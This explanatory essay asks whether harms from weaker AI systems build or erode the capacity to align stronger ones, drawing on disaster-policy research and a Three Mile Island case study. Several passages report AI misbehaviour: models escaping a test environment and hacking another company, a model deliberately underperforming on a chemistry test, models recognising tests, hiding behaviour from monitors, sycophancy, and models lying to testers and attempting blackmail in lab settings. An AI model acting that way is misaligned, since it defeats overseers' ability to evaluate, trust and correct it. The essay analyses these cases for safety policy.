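# Whether harms from weaker AI systems build or erode the capacity to align stronger ones

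## The question and the ways early harm could help or hurt

AI systems already cause harm sometimes, and the companies that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are building much stronger systems. People can still contain and correct the failures of weaker systems, but they might not be able to do so with stronger ones. It is an open question whether the early failures leave companies, governments and researchers better or worse able to make the stronger systems safe.

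Accidents of the same size can have very different effects. Engineers may recover the records, find the cause and change the design, or outsiders may never learn what went wrong and people may come away frightened or blaming one another. Many real events have some of both. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked another company, the AI platform Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). OpenAI later published a technical account and reportedly acknowledged earlier signals that it had not acted on (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). In the first days, though, people were still asking the company for more details (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026).

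### Alignment, and why strength changes the problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could do something else without being noticed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a trivial example of misalignment, in which a chatbot advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic. Its more worrying examples involve models that lie or hide what they can do because this helps them reach some goal.

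Developers cannot write the right behaviour directly into a model, so they train it to imitate an enormous body of human text, then reward the outputs that seem better. The reward is only a proxy for what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

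Anyone watching could see the coin agent fail, but failures start to become harder to see in stronger systems. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake, and that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. CSIS describes a chemistry test in which a model found a note saying that too high a score would rule out its deployment, and reasoned that it should get only some of the questions right. This sort of behaviour is also harder to fix, because when developers penalise it, the model may stop or may produce outputs that the monitor misses, and the two results can look alike from the outside.

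Most of this evidence comes from staged experiments, and experts disagree about how likely a real loss of control is. Some think it implausible. But even if such extreme scenarios never happen, it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked, and this is the main reason to doubt that lessons from weaker systems will transfer to stronger ones on their own.

### Six parts of the capacity to align

The capacity to align is whatever people need in order to align a stronger system before anyone uses it. It breaks down into six parts:

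- Technical knowledge: an understanding of how systems go wrong, tests that catch it, and repairs that hold.
- Money, people and computing power for safety work. Large models are expensive to run, so a safety team without computing power cannot test much.
- Authority to delay or stop a system, in the hands of someone prepared to use it.
- Time, both before a stronger system arrives and between a warning and the next release.
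- Agreement on facts: what happened, why, and how often it happens.
- Cooperation among developers, governments and the public.

An accident can strengthen some parts of this capacity and weaken others, so there is rarely a single answer to whether it helped. The parts also depend on each other. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development, before anyone has decided to use it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards losing control of superhuman AI as the default outcome and favours a halt. Even without that view, a government that suddenly wants to stop a dangerous project cannot do so if it has no way of finding out where the computing is happening.

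Agreement on facts supports cooperation in a similar way. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to climate-game experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know the threshold, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to contribute less.

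### How harm could help

Early harm could help most directly through diagnosis and repair. When a system fails in use, someone notices and keeps the records, investigators reconstruct what happened and find the cause, and developers change the system and check that the failure is gone. Real use produces failures that nobody thought to test for, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives as a reason to collect incidents. The same paper finds that organisations define, classify and report incidents differently, so investigators struggle to compare them and see patterns.

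A repair to one model can be lost in the next. Institutional learning is more durable. It is a lasting change in an organisation's rules, tools or training that makes a failure less likely to recur. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes instrumental learning, in which officials learn whether a policy tool works, from social learning, in which they revise their idea of what the problem is and what causes it. The distinction fits AI companies well enough. A developer learns something about a tool when it blocks the particular shortcut a model used to cheat, and changes its idea of the problem when it asks why its training rewarded cheating. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster is not evidence of either kind of learning, since many such laws send more money to existing programmes without any check on whether they work.

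Accidents can also change what governments are willing to consider. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a sudden, visible event that briefly puts a problem on the political agenda. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and politics form separate streams of activity, and a window for new policy opens when advocates manage to join them. A disaster draws attention to a problem but doesn't supply a solution, so a field with no proposals drafted may miss the window.

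Birkland's *After Disaster* strengthened the idea with studies of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because many disasters raise attention but change little. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings seize attention but seldom change policy, partly because campaigners put forward so many competing accounts of the problem. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that one-off events tend not to open a window for policy change, and that experience with the same problem has to accumulate first.

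Officials usually learn of slow harms from statistics that accumulate. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 falls outside the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over months and across the world. Some AI harms, such as the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, are more like these slow harms than like an oil spill.

Harm can also lead to more investment in safety. Mengesha argues that developers spend too little on resilience because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit, and because they are rewarded for moving quickly. An accident gives a developer more reason to invest if it costs the developer money through lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed product. If the losses fall on others, there is little reason to expect the developer to spend more.

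All of this takes time, and Mengesha doubts there will be enough of it with AI. Coordination in nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness developed over decades of practice, but AI failures may become more severe just as the time to respond shrinks. Researchers also disagree about whether AI accidents will work as warning shots at all. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act against a larger danger of the same kind.

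### How harm could hurt

Suppose a company follows its published safety policy and its AI system still causes harm. Mengesha expects people to lose trust in the whole arrangement of rules and oversight, not just in that company. They may then discount later safety tests, even sound ones, and developers who expect to be disbelieved have less reason to disclose anything. Some distrust is healthy, as when a regulator asks a company for evidence instead of taking its word, but it does damage when people stop believing trustworthy sources.

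Fear can also put AI under the control of security agencies. Securitization means treating an issue as a threat to national security, which justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in a 1998 book, and Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* describes the steps. Someone with standing declares that a thing people value, often the state, faces a threat to its survival. Leaders can then take measures that normal procedure would not allow, but only if the audience accepts the claim. Buzan and his co-authors thought successful securitization was generally bad because it narrows the room for political argument. But Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) mentions critics who think a danger as grave as climate change should be securitized so that governments mobilise the resources to meet it.

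Both sides of that argument have some merit when applied to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the US, the EU and China, treats talk of existential risk as a way of mobilising attention, authority and resources, all of which alignment needs. But *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can also classify information and restrict who takes part, and researchers can't learn from a failure if they can't see its details. A security framing also doesn't reliably lead to caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how it turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Once officials equate leadership in AI with security, almost any rule that slows their own developers seems to help a rival.

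Failures that do little damage carry a different danger, called normalization, in which people grow used to failures. The best-known study of it is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* retells. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, and NASA knew they had a problem. Engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the seals as an acceptable risk. In the hours before the launch of January 28, 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers, who overruled them. Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

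Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but found that the organisation had followed them. Each review started from what the last one had accepted, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that engineers and managers had together arrived at a view of the situation "that allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong". NASA took reassurance from flights that returned with damaged seals, though these were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The habit persisted after the Challenger disaster. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia at launch, another crew of seven died on re-entry, and investigators reached findings similar to those on Challenger. A developer whose models keep breaking small rules without consequence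 faces much the same temptation to take reassurance from the lack of harm.

An accident can also lead to rules aimed at the wrong danger. After September 11, 2001, the US government turned its emergency planning towards terrorism. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* reports Birkland's finding that this shift, and the loss of attention to natural hazards that came with it, eroded the country's capacity to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina later showed. Attention and budgets are limited, so focusing on the last disaster can leave a country less prepared for a different kind. Similarly, a scandal over what a chatbot said could lead to a law about chatbot speech and leave legislators with no appetite for regulating AI systems that act on their own. Reform straight after a disaster may also be premature. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*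 reports Carrigan and Coglianese's argument that disasters can happen even under regulations that work perfectly.

Finally, an accident can leave people with less shared knowledge than they had before. A company that fears lawsuits says little, agencies classify what they find, and critics and rivals offer their own versions instead. Mengesha notes that developers benefit from vagueness in any case, since it preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI itself may lower the quality of the information everyone relies on, as people increasingly use it to generate information at scale. The climate games suggest that cooperation would then suffer.

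### Telling whether an accident helped

Activity after an accident proves little. The Scholars Strategy Network describes several ways in which learning after disasters fails. An inquiry may be too shallow to find anything, as with the White House report on Katrina. Officials may change policy without waiting for the findings: the US government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the September 11 commission. Or a careful inquiry may end in no change at all, because of delay, cost or political opposition. Three questions catch most of these failures and add one that is particular to AI:

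1. Did a lasting change follow, one that outlived the public's attention?
2. Did the change address the cause of the accident?
3. Would it carry over to a stronger system?

Older technologies offer the least guidance on whether safeguards for weaker AI systems will remain useful for stronger ones because, unlike an oil tanker, an AI system may behave differently when it is being inspected. A filter that blocks one kind of harmful answer probably will not remain useful. A legal duty to report failures, or a safety team's power to hold back a release, is more likely to, but both depend on someone noticing the failure.

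Answering yes to all three questions would still not show that the accident caused the change, or that the change did any good. A simple before-and-after comparison is a poor way to establish either. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) is the classic demonstration. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after an unusually deadly year on its roads, and deaths fell the following year. But a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever the police do, because the bad year was partly due to chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular problem in studying accidents, because people reform after the worst ones.

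Improvement after an accident may also have begun before it, or have been caused by something else that changed at the same time. The number of recorded failures may rise because people look for and report more of them after a scandal. These problems are worse for AI because developers replace their models so quickly that the system in use after a reform is often not the one that failed. Better evidence comes from a longer record on both sides of the accident, from companies or countries that had no accident, and from documents that show what reasons decision-makers gave and when. If officials drafted a rule before the accident and passed it a month afterward, the accident may have changed little besides when the rule passed.

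## The arguments over whether AI accidents will serve as warnings

People who expect AI accidents to help usually imagine that a weaker system will do something alarming, engineers will find out why, governments and the public will take it seriously, and developers will change course before stronger systems arrive. Critics have disputed each of these steps.

### The hope that weaker systems will fail openly

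The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that try to gain power nobody meant them to have, for instance by taking money or copying themselves onto other computers. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at telling when someone will catch them. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has already spread to an unknown number of machines may be very hard to remove. Researchers can also try to provoke such behaviour in a contained setting, without waiting for an accident. If systems lie or break out of their test environments, that is evidence that their training methods are not good enough, and getting this evidence early gives people more time to act on it.

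Carlsmith quotes another researcher, Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Garfinkel reasons that they presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same horrible way.

Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to expect this much from warnings. Penalising a model for bad behaviour may only hide the behaviour, and penalising it for lying may even teach it which lies get caught. Even if everyone agrees that current methods are inadequate, some developers may continue because they think the risk is smaller than others do, or because they will accept it for profit or an advantage over rivals. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse decades later.

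Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has aligned them. A more capable system is better at predicting what people are looking for and which attempts they would stop. Carlsmith adds that a system may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see why it should avoid getting caught. In that case, there could be only a short period of open misbehaviour, or none. A fall in incidents would then be hard to interpret, and developers might take it as proof that they had solved the problem.

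Some of this fits what has happened since. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise tests. But warnings still occur. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and people noticed, though nobody knows how many similar cases were missed.

Carlsmith expects serious accidents to prompt wider corrections, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A frightening enough failure might lead to global bans that would otherwise be out of the question. Carlsmith thinks these responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but in 2022 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

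### Learning from failures nobody can explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting work on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they compare AI developers with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire.

On January 27, 1967, fire broke out in the Apollo 1 cabin during a launch rehearsal and killed all three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire. A door had worn away the wire's insulation near a cooling line that tended to leak. They also found that the fire was so deadly because the cabin held pure oxygen and flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch without first venting the cabin, using controls that were behind the fire. NASA changed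 the design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the failure to a part that an engineer designed, because the behaviour came from training. The developer instead retrains the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which was still a problem in August 2025 after months of attempts to fix it. They compare developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was poisoning them.

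Accidents don't teach lessons automatically, but researchers can diagnose some AI failures without understanding everything inside the model. They diagnosed the coin-collecting agent just by moving the coin. Such experiments are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is in one. The Apollo comparison leaves out Challenger, which managers launched even though engineers knew about the faulty seals.

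### Whether safety measures postpone the warning

If some repairs only hide a problem, leaving it visible might seem better. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024), a philosophy paper, takes this idea much further with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a likely death.

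The argument about AI has the same structure and needs four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

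It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and consider several ways out. An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. They reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas doing damage does not. Someone else might accept that failure is coming and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that any would work against a system of unlimited power.

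The most relevant reply is that people learn from failure. A climber who breaks an ankle may change her methods, while one who gets a bruise may not. The paper answers that if using chalk is a mistake on this climb, it is also a mistake on the next, and that organisations are slow to apply lessons. It concedes that it has no decisive argument against one version of the reply, in which a severe first failure would end climbing for good but a mild one would not.

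The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If a safety measure halves the chance of a disaster but makes the disaster 50% worse when it happens, expected damage still falls by a quarter. The argument also applies only to measures that let AI development continue, as chalk helps a climber keep climbing. A reader of *AI Safety* objected on the forum LessWrong that the main measure people such as Yudkowsky propose is a halt, which would get the climber off the wall. The argument does identify a real danger in repairs that suppress visible misbehaviour without removing its cause, since they keep a product on sale and remove the evidence that something is wrong, but it gives no reason to avoid repairs that remove the cause.

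### How people interpret an accident

Even if engineers find the cause of an accident, politicians and the public still have to understand what it means, and some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that they won't unless someone has prepared them. In a hypothetical example, an AI system runs intensive care equipment in many hospitals and lets several thousand patients die, having concluded that this would reduce suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators trace the deaths to the AI system, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some commentators are debating whether hospitals should have kept those patients alive at all.

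On this view, an event changes people's minds only if it contradicts something they already believed. ChatGPT's release in 2022 changed many minds because people had assumed that computers could not converse that well. The failures of weaker AI systems seldom have the same effect, because a failed attempt at something dangerous tends to look clumsy or even funny. Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already happened with models that lied to testers and tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory settings. Most people were unconcerned, partly because the scenarios were contrived and the models did these things only some of the time. The two writers also don't expect harm to rise steadily with capability, with an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doing a tenth of the damage. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds the worry that political groups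 that get their news from different algorithms can no longer hear the same warning.

An accident that frightens people can still make things worse, because being frightened doesn't help anyone understand how alignment works. Governments in the most cautious countries might pass the strictest rules, which would slow the most careful developers and let reckless ones catch up. Officials in a hurry might also adopt bad rules that are hard to undo, and AI researchers who resent those rules could turn against safety work in general. Or a government might conclude that such a powerful technology deserves much more investment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies insist they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. They see Covid-19 as a warning that the world wasted.

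They also describe a shock that did produce drastic action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence in the same way, if enough of them already wanted a ban. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it means an accident can strengthen a bad plan as easily as a good one.

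### Eight conditions, applied to a cyberattack

In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development proposed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to bring about effective action against superintelligence:

1. Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
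4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people experience a distinct moment and do not slowly get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people thought plausible.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
8. Response available: someone has a workable policy ready and is in a position to argue for it.

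Hackers are likely to use AI in a cyberattack that shuts down something people rely on, such as power or fuel. This could easily happen soon, since hackers managed such attacks before they had capable AI. In 2015 an attack on three Ukrainian energy companies cut off power to about 230,000 customers for a few hours. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, led to shortages across the southeastern US. Defenders may get better too, if they can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses first.

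The Colonial Pipeline attack was visceral because drivers queued for petrol. The hackers reached the company's billing systems and never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping anyway. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security field remember it.

Suddenness and surprise are less certain. Any one attack is sudden, but if attacks grow a little worse each month, there may be no single moment that people respond to. Experts have warned about attacks on infrastructure for years, so an attack would need to be exceptionally severe, or AI's part in it exceptionally large, to change many minds. Attributing an attack to AI is easier, because investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by its speed, and the company providing the model may have records. A pandemic would be harder to trace to AI, because a pathogen designed with AI's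 help might look no different from a natural one.

The cyberattack does worst on backlash. The obvious reaction is to demand better defences, many of which use AI. After hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign in 2025, the company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defence. If a hostile country were behind the attack, people would probably direct their anger at that country. The eighth condition depends on how well advocates have prepared and hardly at all on the attack.

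By this checklist, even a frightening cyberattack might not lead to restraint. But the checklist sets a high bar because it comes from advocates of a halt, which would probably require an event that turned people against AI development. An accident can add to the capacity to align without turning people against AI, for example by persuading a government to pay for better testing. The eight conditions also do not cover how much an event reveals about alignment. If a model did exactly what the hackers asked, the cyberattack would show a lot about misuse but very little about whether developers can get a stronger system to do what they intend.

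### A race in which a bigger disaster changes nothing

Even people who understand a warning may feel unable to act on it if their rivals will not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyses two rivals, such as the US and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Tan finds that a bigger possible disaster does not make either rival more cautious.

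Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to whoever comes second, and I the cost of deploying. The system turns out to be aligned with probability π. If it does not, there is a disaster that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Going first and going second are equally attractive when these expressions are equal. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it cancels and leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I. Whether it is better to go first or second therefore depends on the prize, the chance of success and the cost of deploying, but not on how bad the disaster would be.

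Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, worth 100, and the system has an even chance of being aligned. Deploying lowers a side's payoff by 10, and a disaster lowers each side's by 200. The expected payoff is then 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 for going first and −100 for going second, so going first is better by 40. A disaster ten times as large makes both payoffs much lower but leaves the gap at 40. The other rows of the table each change one of these assumptions.

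| Situation | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs each side 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| Disaster costs each side 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |
| Cost 200, and each side gives its rival only a 40% chance of success | −60 | −120 | 60 |
| Cost 2,000, and each side gives its rival only a 40% chance of success | −960 | −1,200 | 240 |
| Cost 200, and the first mover must pay an extra 80 if its system is misaligned | −100 | −100 | 0 |
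| Cost 200, and the side that comes second gets 40% of the prize | −80 | −80 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows are the most worrying for anyone who hopes accidents will help. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, a bigger disaster gives both a stronger reason to build stronger AI first. Tan concludes that a warning shot could then speed up the race.

The disaster term cancels only if the disaster would harm both sides equally and is equally likely whoever deploys. An extra penalty for deploying first would stop the term from cancelling, which is why Tan proposes making developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. After a disaster, there might be nobody left to pay. The term cancels however the two sides divide the prize, but the pressure to deploy first depends on the winner-takes-all assumption. That pressure weakens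 as the loser's share grows and disappears if the two sides split the prize equally.

The comparison also assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, neither would pay for deployment or risk the disaster, and each would get zero in the example, much better than −60. A side that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too. With a disaster cost of only 20, going first would be worth 30, and the same side would deploy regardless. So a warning that raises the expected cost can make a mutual pause worth keeping, even though it can't stop a race in which neither side trusts the other. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study that similarly found that, before a race begins, cooperation becomes stable once the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first.

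Tan treats a warning as news about the size of the disaster, but an accident could also show that alignment methods work less well than developers had thought. In the first row of the table, if both sides cut their estimate of success from 50% to 20%, the advantage of going first drops from 40 to 10, and at 10% it disappears. The advantage shrinks this way only if each side accepts that the bad news applies to its own system, so shared facts about an accident and rules that apply to both sides matter.

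### What can change while a government writes a rule

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

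If an accident happened today and a government took 18 months to bring in a rule in response, the length of tasks that models can handle could double five times in the meantime. The best public models now manage up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and five doublings would raise that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Officials would then be applying the rule to a different kind of system from the one they studied when writing it.

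The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate models would handle tasks only about six times as long after 18 months. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Also, being able to handle tasks 32 times as long does not make a system 32 times as dangerous or as hard to align.

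Some responses are much quicker. Carlsmith notes that a company can quickly decide to recall a product, and in one month at the faster rate, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow by only about 20%. If officials had drafted their rule before the accident and needed six months to pass it, models could by then handle tasks about three times as long.

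## Three Mile Island and the American nuclear industry

A rule that takes years to write can still do a lot of good if the technology changes little in the meantime. American nuclear power changed little after March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Records of the same plants from before and after the accident suggest that they became safer. But electric utilities also stopped ordering new reactors, and many people blame the accident for that.

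### A valve that stuck at two plants

The reactor heated water in a sealed loop under high pressure. This water passed its heat to a second loop, which made steam to drive a turbine. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors, describes what went wrong. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and must stay under water. A relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it as steam.

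Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the fuel, so the operators relied on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. Because that level was high, they thought the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply, and the fuel overheated. Little radiation escaped. The two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effects on their health.

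Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who saw how much worse it could have been urged colleagues to send operators clear instructions about the emergency water, but the company sent none.

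President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the 1979 accident. It found that NRC staff at several levels of the agency had also raised the problem with the pressurizer level, but nobody had passed the warning on to the plants. The commission thought the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency water running, but it didn't blame them alone. Their training was poor, their instructions were confusing, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a large pipe breaking, and after years without harm to any member of the public, a belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction. Vaughan later found something similar at NASA.

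### Inspection by other utilities

The utilities started to organise before the commission reported. One of their leaders later told the NRC that by April and May 1979 many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other on safety. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), a statistical study of the accident's aftermath, reports that every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980.

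INPO sends teams to inspect each plant against standards that are often stricter than the law. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who can take good ideas home. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that more than 600 people were on short loans in 2006. INPO also circulates reports of faults at one plant to all the others, which nobody had done after the 1977 near miss. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explains that managers can compare their reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

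INPO's members keep its inspection reports confidential and try to keep them out of lawsuits. This makes it easier to be candid, as with confidential near-miss reporting in aviation, but it also prevents the public from checking how well INPO does its job.

INPO has no legal power over its members. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never needed to do by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. The industry's collective insurer reads the inspection reports, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* notes that a plant's score is a factor in what its owner pays for insurance. In its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening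 them until they had dealt with particular safety problems.

The NRC made changes too, stationing at least two inspectors at every plant, requiring plants to report serious events immediately, and pressing for better control rooms and training. David and colleagues report that utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of operating reactors grew by only two-thirds.

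This did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades. By INPO's own account, it then sent out recommendations that every American nuclear plant carried out, so this time the warning reached the other operators.

### How much safer the plants became

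The figures below come from David and colleagues, INPO, and the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. A significant event is one with serious implications for safety, such as damaged safety equipment. The capacity factor is the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it produces.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 100) | 100 in 1976–79 | 80 in 1980–85, 51 in 1986–91 | David and colleagues |
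| Significant events per plant | Almost 2.5 in 1985 | 0.1 in 2007 | NRC |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all plants | Over 500 in 1985 | About 50 in 2007 | NRC |
| Typical capacity factor | 63% in the early 1980s | Above 91% in 2007 | INPO |

Only the first row includes years before the accident, so it is the best evidence. Most unplanned outages begin with a sudden shutdown that puts heavy stress on the equipment and makes further failures more likely. David and colleagues followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation. They modelled the risk of an unplanned outage at time t after a restart as

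λ(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here λ(t) is a curve common to all the plants, a is a number for each plant in each period, and x stands for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. Comparing a plant's values of a across periods shows how its risk changed. The model includes only time when a reactor was running, so time spent switched off doesn't lower a plant's estimated risk.

Improvement at these plants sped up after 1985, when the biggest reforms were taking effect. Practice might also explain the improvement, since crews get better at running a plant as it ages, but that sort of progress usually slows after the first decade.

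Luck could explain part of the improvement. Of the 15 plants with the worst records before the accident, 12 clearly improved, compared with only 3 of the 15 with the best, and regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the best plants didn't get worse, but a general improvement could have hidden their return towards the average. Still, regression can't easily explain why the average risk across all 47 plants fell by half, because the study included every sizeable plant operating by the start of 1976, whether its record was good or bad.

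It is harder to say which reform caused the improvement. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to use as a comparison. Congress had authorised the resident inspectors in 1977, so part of the reform was under way before the accident. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, point out that state commissions also became less willing to let utilities recover their operating costs, which gave owners a financial reason to run plants better. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that credits some of the safety gains to a 1988 requirement that each plant systematically assess what could go wrong and how likely it was. Several of these changes were themselves responses to the accident, so they cast more doubt on INPO's role in the improvement than on the accident's.

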